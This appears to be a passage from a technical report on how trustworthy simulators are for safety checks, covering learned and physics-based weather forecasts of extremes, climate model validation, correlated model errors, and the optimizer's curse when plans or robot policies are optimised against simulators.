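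The center first used learned simulators in its operations in 2025, and one of them, Google DeepMind's, was often better than the official forecast. Three days ahead, the average of its ensemble had a position error of 123 km, against 151 km for the official forecast and 238 km for GFS, the main US physics-based global simulator. At five days, the official forecast had a slightly smaller error, at 312 km against 321 km for Google DeepMind's and 323 km for ECMWF's physics-based simulator. ECMWF's simulator, however, had little or no skill at predicting hurricane winds.

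### From forecast to warning

The National Hurricane Center issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or a storm surge, and a warning about 36 hours before. Its 36-hour forecasts missed the storm's position by an average of 80 km in 2025. The forecasts tend to be more accurate when US watches and warnings are in effect, probably because aircraft are then measuring the storm. Those measurements give the simulator a more accurate starting state, which improves safety decisions.

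Four days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in October 2025, the National Hurricane Center's forecast path was only about 13 miles (21 km) off, according to WeatherNation's *Atlantic Hurricane Season Closes Near Normal*. The center also gave almost three days' notice that Melissa would arrive as a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class. It made a more dangerous kind of error with Hurricane Erick, underestimating how much the storm would strengthen before it reached southern Mexico. Anyone preparing for the forecast winds would have prepared for too weak a storm.

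The center's best-known graphic is the forecast cone. At each lead time, forecasters draw a circle that would have contained the storm's centre in two-thirds of the forecasts from the past five years. The centre should therefore be outside the circle for any given lead time about a third of the time. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle has a radius of 176 km at three days and 370 km at five. The cone shows only where the storm's centre may go, and harmful winds and flooding can extend far beyond it, so checking whether a town is outside the cone is a very weak safety check.

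The government's official targets do not mention misses or false alarms. They require the average two-day error to stay below a limit, which in 2025 was 96 km for position and 19 km/h for wind. The center missed both, the first narrowly. For rapid intensification, it uses a score called the critical success index:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

This measure penalises a miss and a false alarm equally, although an unexpected Category 5 hurricane is usually much worse than an unnecessary evacuation. No single miss rate could suit every evacuation or flood warning, because the cost-loss rule sets different thresholds for a hospital that needs two days to move its patients and a driver who can leave in an hour.

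Flood warnings also need a second simulator to turn rain into river flow, and errors in the rain forecast carry over into its results. ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026) describes a learned river simulator trained on real weather forecasts as well as historical data. This is sensible because a simulator trained only on accurate rainfall data may perform poorly on forecasts that contain errors.

### Why the best average forecast can miss the extremes

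Suppose that, given the observations, there is a 90% chance that next Tuesday will reach 34 °C and a 10% chance that it will reach 42 °C. A simulator trained to minimise the average squared error will predict the mean, 34.8 °C. Over many such days, its typical error (root mean square) is 2.4 °C. A physics-based simulator that computes one possible future will predict 34 °C on most of these days and 42 °C on a few. If the days on which it predicts 42 °C are no more likely than the others to be hot, its typical error is 3.4 °C.

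The learned simulator is clearly more accurate on average. But its forecasts never reach 40 °C, so a check with a limit of 40 °C would pass all of these days, including those that reach 42 °C. An ensemble of 50 runs avoids this problem because about 5 of the runs would reach 42 °C each time, which gives the correct probability of 10%.

Many of the best-known learned simulators, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, give a single forecast and were trained to minimise average error. Others produce ensembles of forecasts, including Google DeepMind's GenCast and the ensemble version of AIFS, which ECMWF put into operation in July 2025. Much of the dispute about learned simulators and extreme weather comes from treating the two types alike.

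### Record heat, cold and wind

In early 2025, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* reported that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based simulators overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A much larger study by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), first appeared in August 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. It compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned simulator, Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast.

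The study found the most extreme values for each place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, the period that supplied most of the training data. It then examined every case in 2020 that broke one of these records, including about 163,000 heat records. The learned simulators mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but larger errors on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times.

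The learned simulators were also biased in the dangerous direction, predicting too few records and underestimating how extreme they would be. The bias grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. A fixed correction would therefore be too small for the worst events. The learned simulators also tended to miss the same records, so agreement among them would be weak evidence of safety.

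Zhang also co-wrote a paper that partly revises this picture, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers point out that looking only at records that occurred rewards a simulator for predicting too many, so they also counted false alarms, using forecasts one to ten days ahead in 2022. In the table, "Missed" is the share of real records that the simulator did not predict, and "False" is the share of predicted records that did not occur. Aurora is a learned simulator from Microsoft.

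| Simulator | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind, but it predicted about 50% more heat records than occurred. Aurora gave far fewer false alarms but missed nine out of ten wind records. HRES ranks first on a score that ignores false alarms, while Aurora generally ranks first on one that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. For a safety check, a miss is usually the more serious error, so Aurora's low rate of false alarms and good average score would not make up for its misses.

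Biegert and colleagues also found that the four simulators contain similar amounts of information about when records will occur, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. They differ mainly in how readily they predict extreme values. A user could therefore reduce GraphCast's misses by raising the alarm when its forecast comes close to a record, but this would also produce more false alarms. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports this, because GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings after a statistical correction. But when Zhang and colleagues varied the alarm threshold for the 2020 forecasts, HRES still did better than GraphCast. The studies used different years, versions and reference data, so they do not show which simulator would be best after correction.

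### Learned ensembles change the result for heat

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem of single forecasts by comparing ensembles for 2022. Two were learned, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and its successor WeatherNext 2. The other two were ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and a statistically corrected version of it. The last column divides the number of heat records that occurred by the number the ensemble's probabilities implied three days ahead, so 1 is ideal.

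| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Same, at weather stations | Real records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 39–45% | 62–63% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | not given | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 50–52% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 50–52% | 0.97 |

For record heat, the learned ensembles had far fewer misses and gave more trustworthy probabilities. When the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble gave a 10% chance of a record, the actual chance was about 15% on average. The statistical correction removed most of the complete misses but made records seem too likely. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in every run ECMWF had started 12 or 36 hours earlier, but the learned ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the real one.

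The learned ensembles did worse against weather stations, where half of the heat records were hotter than every run. Even a perfect ensemble would do worse on records than on ordinary days, because records are selected for having turned out unusually hot. Some of the gap also probably arises because a thermometer measures one spot, while a forecast covers a grid cell many kilometres across. But a person or machine outdoors is exposed to the temperature at one spot, so a heat check based on these ensembles would need an extra margin for local differences.

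The study covers only heat in one year, and ECMWF has since improved its physics-based ensemble. The study also defines records relative to the years up to 2017, but developers often fine-tune operational simulators on later data, so some of the 2022 "records" may not exceed everything in the training data. Wessel and colleagues accept that learned simulators may still have trouble with events outside the range of their training data.

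### Cyclones and rain

Learned ensembles have also done well on tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three of them on 178 cyclones. The two operational ensembles had a larger advantage over ECMWF's ensemble near cyclones than across the globe. Rapid intensification is harder to predict. In *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, most global simulators, both learned and physics-based, had little or no ability to predict it. The exceptions were a learned simulator trained for extreme events and learned forecasts with a statistical correction.

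There is less evidence on record rain, which Zhang and colleagues left out because the standard reference data are unreliable for it. They do cite a case in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions. They also cite an experiment in which the learned simulator FourCastNet became much better at predicting strong cyclones when its training data included such storms. A learned simulator may therefore be able to predict an event that is new to one place, but its prediction is a poor basis for a verdict of "safe" if the training data contain no similar event from anywhere.

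## Climate models: predictions that cannot be tested before they are needed

A climate model simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice over decades or centuries. People often have to act on its results long before they can check them. An engineer designing a sea wall to last until 2080, for example, has to choose its height now.

Climate models use much the same physics as weather simulators, which start from today's atmosphere and predict the temperature on a particular day. Climate projections instead give statistics, such as the average temperature in the 2050s or the usual number of days above 40 °C, for an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions. If actual emissions differ from that path, the projection can be wrong even if the model simulates the climate correctly.

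Projections also get far fewer tests. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluating one takes years or decades of measurements, so climate researchers rely more on checking individual physical processes.

### Physical laws and fitted formulas

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells. It computes how air, water and heat move between them from physical laws, such as the conservation of energy. But a cell can be 160 km wide, and most clouds are far smaller. The model therefore uses a fitted formula to estimate the clouds from the cell's average conditions. A well-known formula from the meteorologist Hilding Sundqvist gives the cloudy share of a cell as

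cloud cover = 1 − √[(1 − h)/(1 − h₀)]

where h is the average relative humidity and h₀ is the humidity at which clouds start to form somewhere in the cell. No physical law fixes h₀. In a cell with 85% humidity, the formula gives a cloud cover of 13% if h₀ is 80%, but 29% if h₀ is 70%.

Low clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. If warming reduces them, the surface absorbs more sunlight and warms further, so an error in the cloud formula can cause a large error in projected warming. Finer grids reduce the need for such formulas. According to the European Geosciences Union, models can begin to simulate tall storm clouds directly from physics when grid cells are about 5 km wide. Thin, low clouds need much smaller cells.

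Modellers adjust constants such as h₀ until the results look realistic. *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming* (Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that modellers tune most models, directly or indirectly, to the observed temperature record, so a match with that record is weak evidence that a model is accurate.

### How past projections turned out

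*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by testing each projection only on the years after its publication. It compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with measurements up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed trend, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

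Some of these errors came from wrong assumptions about emissions. To separate them from errors in the physics, the researchers compared warming with forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences. For each projection, and for the real world, they calculated

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and 3.7 watts per square metre (W/m²) is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projects 0.9 °C of warming from 1.8 W/m² of forcing, but the real figures turn out to be 0.6 °C and 1.2 W/m². The projection is 50% too high, yet both pairs of figures give 1.85 °C per doubling, so the model's response to forcing was right.

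With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known example is the middle scenario that climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It overestimated warming by about 54%, but its forcing grew 27% faster than real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an overestimate of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty.

Even if a climate model responds correctly to forcing, its sea-level projection can be wrong because the assumed emissions were wrong. An engineer designing a sea wall therefore has to leave a margin for errors in the assumed emissions as well as in the physics.

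The correction also did not improve the average score, which was 0.69 with and without it on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no warming. Several projections from the 1970s had been accurate partly because two errors cancelled. They ignored the time the deep ocean takes to warm, which made the projected warming too fast, and left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow. One projection from 1970 scored 0.91 on temperature but only 0.41 after the correction.

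The 17 projections amount to fewer than 17 independent tests, because three are scenarios from Hansen's 1988 model and all 17 predict global average warming over overlapping periods. They are good evidence that climate models can predict that warming, but they do not show whether the models can predict rainfall or heatwaves in a particular place.

*Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 article by Hausfather on Skeptical Science, covers three generations of newer models from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. In the table, a generation's "range" is the middle 90% of its runs.

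| Generation | Average model warming since 1970, compared with observed | Observed warming over roughly the last 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 (run around 2004) | about the same | above the range |
| CMIP5 (run around 2011) | about 10% faster | near or above the top of the range |
| CMIP6 (run around 2020) | about 23–25% faster | close to the average |
| CMIP6 without the fastest-warming models | similar to CMIP5 | within the range |

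The oldest generation of models matches the whole period best, while the newest matches the last two decades best. Hausfather thinks it is too early to say which comparison is the better guide. The world has warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the past 15 years, but humans may have caused only about 0.27 °C of that, with natural variability adding the rest. An apparent slowdown between 1998 and 2012 also misled people, and it largely vanished in later years.

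Sea-level projections have also been tested over decades. In 1996, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected a rise of about 8 cm over 30 years, and the actual rise was 9 cm, according to *Sea levels are rising as predicted*. But the projection underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated other contributions by at least 1 cm. If the ice sheets melt faster in future, those errors may no longer offset each other. The latest projections start in 2020. Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026) consider it impossible for now to validate them against observations, and tested the IPCC's previous set instead in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*.

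### Errors that many models share

The CMIP6 models warm too fast on average because they include a group of "hot models", some of which warm by more than 5 °C in the long run if carbon dioxide doubles. Much of the extra warming comes from how these models simulate clouds. For the warming projections in its 2021 report, the IPCC combined the models with other evidence instead of using their plain average.

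Other errors affect nearly every model. Most models predict that the eastern tropical Pacific warmed more than the west in recent decades, but the west warmed more. Simpson and colleagues compared 495 simulations with the observed change in the temperature difference between the two regions from 1979 to 2023. Only one simulation showed a change as large as the best estimate from observations, and only 20 exceeded the lowest estimate. Excessive warming in the Pacific probably contributes to excessive global warming in the models.

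Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Lin and Watanabe (2026), in *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy in the tropical Pacific warming pattern*, blame a faulty link between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The west–east difference grew by 0.47 °C over 44 years but shrank by 0.05 °C in the average of their models. When they replaced the simulated pattern associated with Atlantic warming with the observed one, the models' average became a growth of 0.29 °C. This shows how much of the gap the faulty pattern could explain, but not why the models produce it.
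- Kang, Putrasahan and colleagues (2026), in *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy*, point to small ocean eddies and low clouds. Their model has cells of 5 km in the ocean and 10 km in the atmosphere, and it reproduced the cooling of both the south-eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean.
- Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *A Climate Change Signal in the Tropical Pacific* describes a study that attributes a growing part of the observed pattern to rising carbon dioxide. If so, the models get the response to greenhouse gases wrong, and waiting for natural variability to reverse will not close the gap.

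Kang and colleagues' result is promising, but it comes from a single run. They cite an analysis of seven other high-resolution models in which finer grids did not consistently help. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle*, the next step is to find out which features of the model made the difference.

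In western Europe, the models' shared error is dangerous because they underestimate how fast extreme heat is increasing. *Heat extremes in Western Europe increasing faster than simulated* (Vautard, Cattiaux and colleagues, 2023) reports that the hottest day of the summer had warmed by 3.4 °C for each degree of global warming since 1950. Only 4 of 273 simulations showed a faster increase. About 0.8 °C of the 3.4 °C came from changes in the winds, which now blow from the south more often. None of the 170 simulations examined for this effect reproduced a contribution that large.

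Chance could explain part of the mismatch, since the observed climate is only one of many that could have occurred. The mismatch was still statistically significant after Vautard and colleagues allowed for the fact that, among many regions, some will disagree with the models by luck. They see two possible causes. If the models underestimate how winds respond to greenhouse gases, their projections of future heat are too low. If the models underestimate slow natural variability, the range of possible heat is wider than the simulations suggest.

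Cleaner air may also have contributed. *Decreasing aerosols increase the European summer diurnal temperature range* reports that the fall in aerosols (fine particles, many from pollution) has warmed European days and cooled nights since the 1980s, increasing the temperature difference by about 0.5 °C. In the two models tested, the effects of aerosols and clouds were generally weaker than in the observations.

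Whether the models fail this test depends partly on the measure. Simpson and colleagues list western Europe's summer warming as a discrepancy. But Shaw, a lead author of their review, lists European summer heatwave trends since 1979 as a success in slides with the same title. For a railway or a power line, the single hottest day may matter most.

The unusual warmth of 2023 and 2024 led people to ask whether models were underestimating global warming too. In 2024, the world was more than 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* estimates human-caused warming at 1.36 °C and attributes the rest to El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific, and an unusually warm North Atlantic. Projections of long-term averages do not predict the timing of such events, so two hot years are weak evidence that the projections are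 wrong.

Stronger evidence comes from changes in the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it sends back to space. The imbalance averaged 0.79 W/m² for 2006–18 and 1.12 W/m² for 2013–25, according to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming*. Mauritsen and colleagues (2025), summarised in Eos, found that the imbalance was almost double what models had predicted. The likely reason is that the Earth now reflects less sunlight, possibly because of aerosols or sea-temperature patterns that the models misrepresent.

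### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Averaging the results of several simulators reduces their errors only if the errors differ. Suppose n models have errors with the same variance s² and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Each error then has a shared part with variance r·s², which is identical in every model, and an individual part with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging divides only the individual part by n, so the variance of the average is

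s²·[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, this falls towards r·s² but never below it. If r is 0.5, even an unlimited number of models is only as good as two independent ones. If r is 0.25, the limit is four.

The spread across models does not measure the error they share, because that error moves all of them in the same direction. If each model has a typical error of s and the errors of any two models have correlation r, the standard deviation across models is about s·√(1 − r), so the models agree more closely when they share more of their errors. At r = 0.9, the spread is 0.32s, while the typical error of the average is about 0.95s.

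A builder who mistakes agreement between simulators for accuracy can set the margin much too small. Suppose 36 simulators predict the tilt of the water in the robot's glass. Each has no overall bias and an error standard deviation of 1°, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5. The predictions have a spread of 0.71°. If the builder assumes that the errors are independent, they will calculate a standard error of 0.71°/√36, or 0.12°, for the average and conclude that a margin of 0.36° is enough for a one-in-a-thousand risk. The average's error actually has a standard deviation of 0.72°, so the margin should be 2.2°. With a margin of 0.36°, a case that barely passes has about a 31% chance of exceeding the limit.

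Climate models share assumptions, fitted formulas and sometimes large parts of their code. A modelling centre may also contribute several versions of one model, so Gyuleva and colleagues gave each family of models equal weight, which made little difference to their results. But models from different centres can still share an error, as most do in the Pacific. Estimating r requires real outcomes, which are scarce for the conditions that matter most.

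### Using the past to narrow the range

Researchers also try to give more weight to models that match the past. The simplest method is to drop the models that seem least realistic. In 2022, Hausfather and colleagues kept only the CMIP6 models with a plausible transient climate response, which is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The remaining models project 1.5 °C of warming around 2030, compared with around 2025 for the full set.

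An emergent constraint uses all the models instead. For each model, researchers plot something measurable, such as its recent warming trend, against its transient climate response. If the points lie close to a line, they find the observed trend on that line and read off the response. The method needs a physical reason for the relationship, and it fails if all the models share an error in the measured quantity.

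Gyuleva and colleagues show how much the estimated response depends on the measurement used. The surface warming trend for 1981–2024 gave a response of 1.2–2.2 °C, with a best estimate of 1.7 °C. Satellite measurements of the energy imbalance for 2001–2024 gave 1.8–3.0 °C, with a best estimate of 2.4 °C. Each best estimate was outside the other estimate's range, and no model matched both measurements within the uncertainty.

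The researchers brought the estimates closer together by using the same recent period for both measurements and filtering out some natural variability. They then proposed a range of 1.9–2.6 °C. Most earlier estimates based on temperature had an upper limit below 2.4 °C, so some of the hot models that others had excluded may be realistic. But He (2026) found that models with high climate sensitivity did worse at reproducing the observed temperature difference between the northern and southern oceans. A builder who used only one of these measurements could become confident that the hot models are realistic or that they are not, depending on the measurement.

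These choices can greatly change a projection used for planning. Douville (2026), in *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth*, used temperature and the energy imbalance to constrain when the Earth will start to gain heat more slowly. Even with low emissions, this slowdown is very unlikely before the early 2040s, more than ten years later than in the unadjusted projections.

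A more basic objection is that matching the past does not guarantee a match under new conditions. Aerosols illustrate this, because they cool the planet and hide some of the warming from greenhouse gases. In this invented example, two models match the same past warming of 1.0 °C:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per W/m² of forcing | 0.5 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Past greenhouse gas forcing | 3 W/m² | 3 W/m² |
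| Past aerosol forcing | −1 W/m² | −1.75 W/m² |
| Past warming | 1.0 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Warming with 5 W/m² from greenhouse gases and no aerosols | 2.5 °C | 4.0 °C |

Any weighting based on past temperature would give the models equal weight, although their projections differ by 1.5 °C. Separate measurements of the aerosol effect could distinguish them. Simpson and colleagues describe a real case in which matching one observation depended on an error elsewhere in the simulation. In the CMIP5 generation, only simulations with too much global warming reproduced the observed loss of Arctic sea ice.

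### Whether anyone can validate a climate model

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, 1994) argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. Such systems are open, meaning that unmeasured influences can always affect them. If a model disagrees with observations, the fault may lie in the model, its inputs or the measurements. If it agrees, two errors may have cancelled out, and a different model might agree just as well. Successful predictions can therefore support a model to some degree but cannot prove it true.

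The record since then supports much of this argument. Errors cancelled each other out in the temperature projections of the 1970s, the sea-level projection of 1996 and simulations of Arctic sea ice. But the argument applies to almost any simulator used outside a laboratory, including one for a kitchen robot, and people still have to decide which simulators to use.

Philosophers of science have replied that a model does not have to be true to be useful. Wendy Parker's *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) argued that researchers should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. NASA likewise defines validation in terms of a model's intended uses. Oreskes and colleagues' objection does not rule out this kind of test, because a model can be wrong about many things and still be accurate enough for one decision.

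Simpson and colleagues' review of current climate models lists 27 trends and counts 10 as successes, 7 as partial successes, 6 as discrepancies and 4 as uncertain. The successes include global average temperature and the total amount of water vapour in the air. In a partial success, the models get the direction of the trend right but not its size. That can be enough to identify a danger, but not to set a safety margin, which depends on the size.

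Showing that a model is fit for its purpose is harder when the purpose involves conditions that have never occurred, because the model cannot be tested directly. The evidence has to come from physical understanding and from tests of the separate processes in the model. For the sea wall, models are good enough to show that the sea will keep rising, but uncertainty about the ice sheets makes it much harder to predict the height needed in 2080. The engineer can rely less on that prediction by building foundations strong enough for a taller wall and raising the wall later if measurements show it is necessary.

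## When plans are optimised against the simulator

Most of the error figures so far come from cases chosen without regard to their simulated results. A planner, however, simulates many plans and submits the one with the best result, which is often a plan that would turn out worse in reality than in simulation. Tests on ordinary plans therefore understate the error on the plans submitted for the safety check.

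### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, even when the estimates have no bias. If ten options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 too high.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that works for any shape of error distribution. It compares the chosen plan, A, with the plan that is really best, B. A's simulated score is at least as high as B's, and its real score is no higher than B's, so the simulator overestimates A by at least as much as it overestimates B. The simulator's average error on B is zero, because B is the best plan whatever the simulator predicts. Its average error on A is therefore zero or more.

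The effect is weaker when the options really differ, but the original paper overstated how much weaker. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average overestimate from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart.

Suppose a planner's candidates have real safety margins with standard deviation t, and the simulator adds independent errors with standard deviation s. If both are normal, the simulated margins have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²). The best of N simulated margins is on average m times that far above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (2.51 for 100 draws and 3.85 for 10,000). On average, a share s²/(t² + s²) of that lead is error, so the expected overestimate is

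m·s²/√(t² + s²)

With t and s both equal to 1, it is about 1.8 for 100 plans and 2.7 for 10,000.

For the glass of water, suppose the real tilts of the candidate plans average 6°, t and s are both 1°, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest simulated tilt. The last two columns give the chance that the glass will really tilt more than 5° under a plan with the simulated tilt shown.

| Plans simulated | Simulated tilt of chosen plan | Average real tilt | Risk if the builder ignores selection | Actual risk |
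|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8° | 4.9° | 12% | 45% |
| 100 | 2.5° | 4.2° | 0.5% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.6° | 3.3° | 0.0004% | 0.7% |

A longer search finds a safer plan, but the builder's estimate of the risk falls much faster than the risk itself. The estimate is about 25 times too low with 100 plans and about 1,700 times too low with 10,000.

Smith and Winkler correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the average before using it. In this example, the builder would halve each estimate's distance from the average of 6°, which turns a simulated 2.5° into about 4.2°. The same correction works however many plans the planner tries, but the builder has to know the average and spread of the real tilts as well as the simulator's error. Ben-Haim asks where those distributions would come from, and the builder may have no good way to estimate them for a new kind of plan.

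The result also depends on the errors being normally distributed. If they follow the heavy-tailed t distribution used earlier, with the same standard deviation, the search mostly selects plans with the simulator's largest errors. The expected overestimate for the best of 10,000 plans rises from 2.7 to about 17, and the plan's real margin falls from 2.7 to about 0.3 better than average.

### Searches that found faults in the physics

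*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples from programs that repeatedly keep and vary the best-scoring designs. In one example, published in 1994, Karl Sims used this method to breed simulated creatures that could swim and jump. The simulator calculated motion in a simple way that became inaccurate at high speeds. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that they gained energy from the errors and swam unrealistically fast. Others knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air.

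In another case, physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and a similar program used it to search for low-energy arrangements. The program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search found arrangements that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The model had been tested on arrangements that physicists considered plausible, but the search was not limited to those.

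A search can also exploit the scoring rule, even when the physics is right. Sims's early walking creatures evolved to be tall and fall over, because falling gave them a high average speed. A safety check has the same weakness if its rule for scoring harm measures the wrong thing.

### Learned simulators that predict success too often

Learned simulators are vulnerable because many predict success for actions that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot movements, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early, and carried them out to see which failed. On one set of tasks in LIBERO, a benchmark that runs in a physics simulator, a learned simulator predicted success for 80% of the failed movements and distinguished them from successful ones no better than chance. For 27 of 30 failed attempts on a real arm, another learned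 simulator predicted an outcome that looked more like success than failure.

Other papers have found the same bias. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing learned simulators showed failed grasps as successful, although it used a physics simulator as the reference. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both learned simulators tested made tasks look easier than they were on the real robot.

These tests measured the errors without optimising against them. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy trained inside such a simulator is rewarded for some grasps that would fail in reality, so training makes those grasps more common. As the policy changes, its actions also move away from the data that the simulator learned from, and the predictions get worse. In the paper's LIBERO tests, an earlier method that trained policies in a fixed learned simulator improved success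 on three groups of tasks, but success on long tasks stayed at 13.8%. This result fits the explanation but does not measure how often the policy exploited false successes.

Training in a learned simulator can also work well. *World4RL* (2025) refined policies entirely inside a learned simulator, and they then succeeded in 93.3% of trials on six real tasks. The simulator's training data included 50 random movement sequences per task as well as expert demonstrations, so it probably contained many failures. But every trial of a task started from the same arrangement of objects, so the result is little evidence of how the policies would perform in unfamiliar scenes.

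### Simulation optimisation bias

Policies trained in physics engines can exploit errors too. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. They train a policy on n simulators with randomly drawn masses, friction coefficients and delays. If Ĵₙ(θ) is the average score of policy θ on those n simulators, and J(θ) is its average over all the simulators they could have drawn, then

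bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

where each maximum is over all policies and E is the average over random draws of the n simulators. The bias is never negative, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. It shrinks as n grows, because each policy's average score becomes more accurate.

Nobody can compute the bias directly, because that would require knowing the best possible policy. Muratore and colleagues' method, SPOTA, estimates a related quantity:

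1. It trains a candidate policy on one set of random simulators.
2. It draws several new sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference policy on the reference's own simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise.
4. It averages the references' advantage and calculates an upper confidence limit for it. If the limit is too high, it starts again with more simulators.

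If training were perfect, the expected advantage would equal the candidate's real shortfall from the best policy plus the simulation optimisation bias, so a small advantage would mean that both are small. In practice, a reference policy may not be the best one for its simulators. Some references even did worse than the candidate, which can make the estimate too low.

The researchers tested the policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed every trial with the pole and all but two with the ball.

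### Randomising the simulator and predicting transfer

Policies trained on randomised simulators mostly worked on both machines, which is good evidence for randomisation. It is weaker evidence for SPOTA's method of choosing a policy by its predicted transfer as well as its simulated score, because a rival method that randomised the simulators without estimating transfer also mostly worked.

SPOTA's confidence limit applies only to simulators drawn from the same distribution. If the real friction is outside that distribution's range, or every simulator leaves out the play in the gears, the limit can be low for a policy that fails on the real machine. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) addresses the first problem by using results from the real robot to adjust the distribution of parameters, but this doesn't help with physics that no parameter represents.

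*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions on the set of simulators, a policy trained with domain randomization performs nearly as well as the best policy for the real system. The total gap in score grows more slowly than the length of the task. This is reassuring for average performance but not for safety, because one serious collision may lower the score for a long task by only a few points.

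### Keeping plans where the simulator works

A planner can also subtract a penalty from the score of any plan that leaves the region where the builder has tested the simulator. Suppose it has 50 plans inside that region and 50 outside. The simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 inside the region and 2 outside, while the real margins have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups.

| | Tested region | Outside it |
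|---|---|---|
| Best simulated margin, compared with the average plan | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Real margin of that plan, compared with the average plan | +2.0 | +1.0 |

Without a penalty, the planner usually picks a plan from outside the region because it looks twice as good as the best-looking plan inside, even though its real advantage is only half as large.

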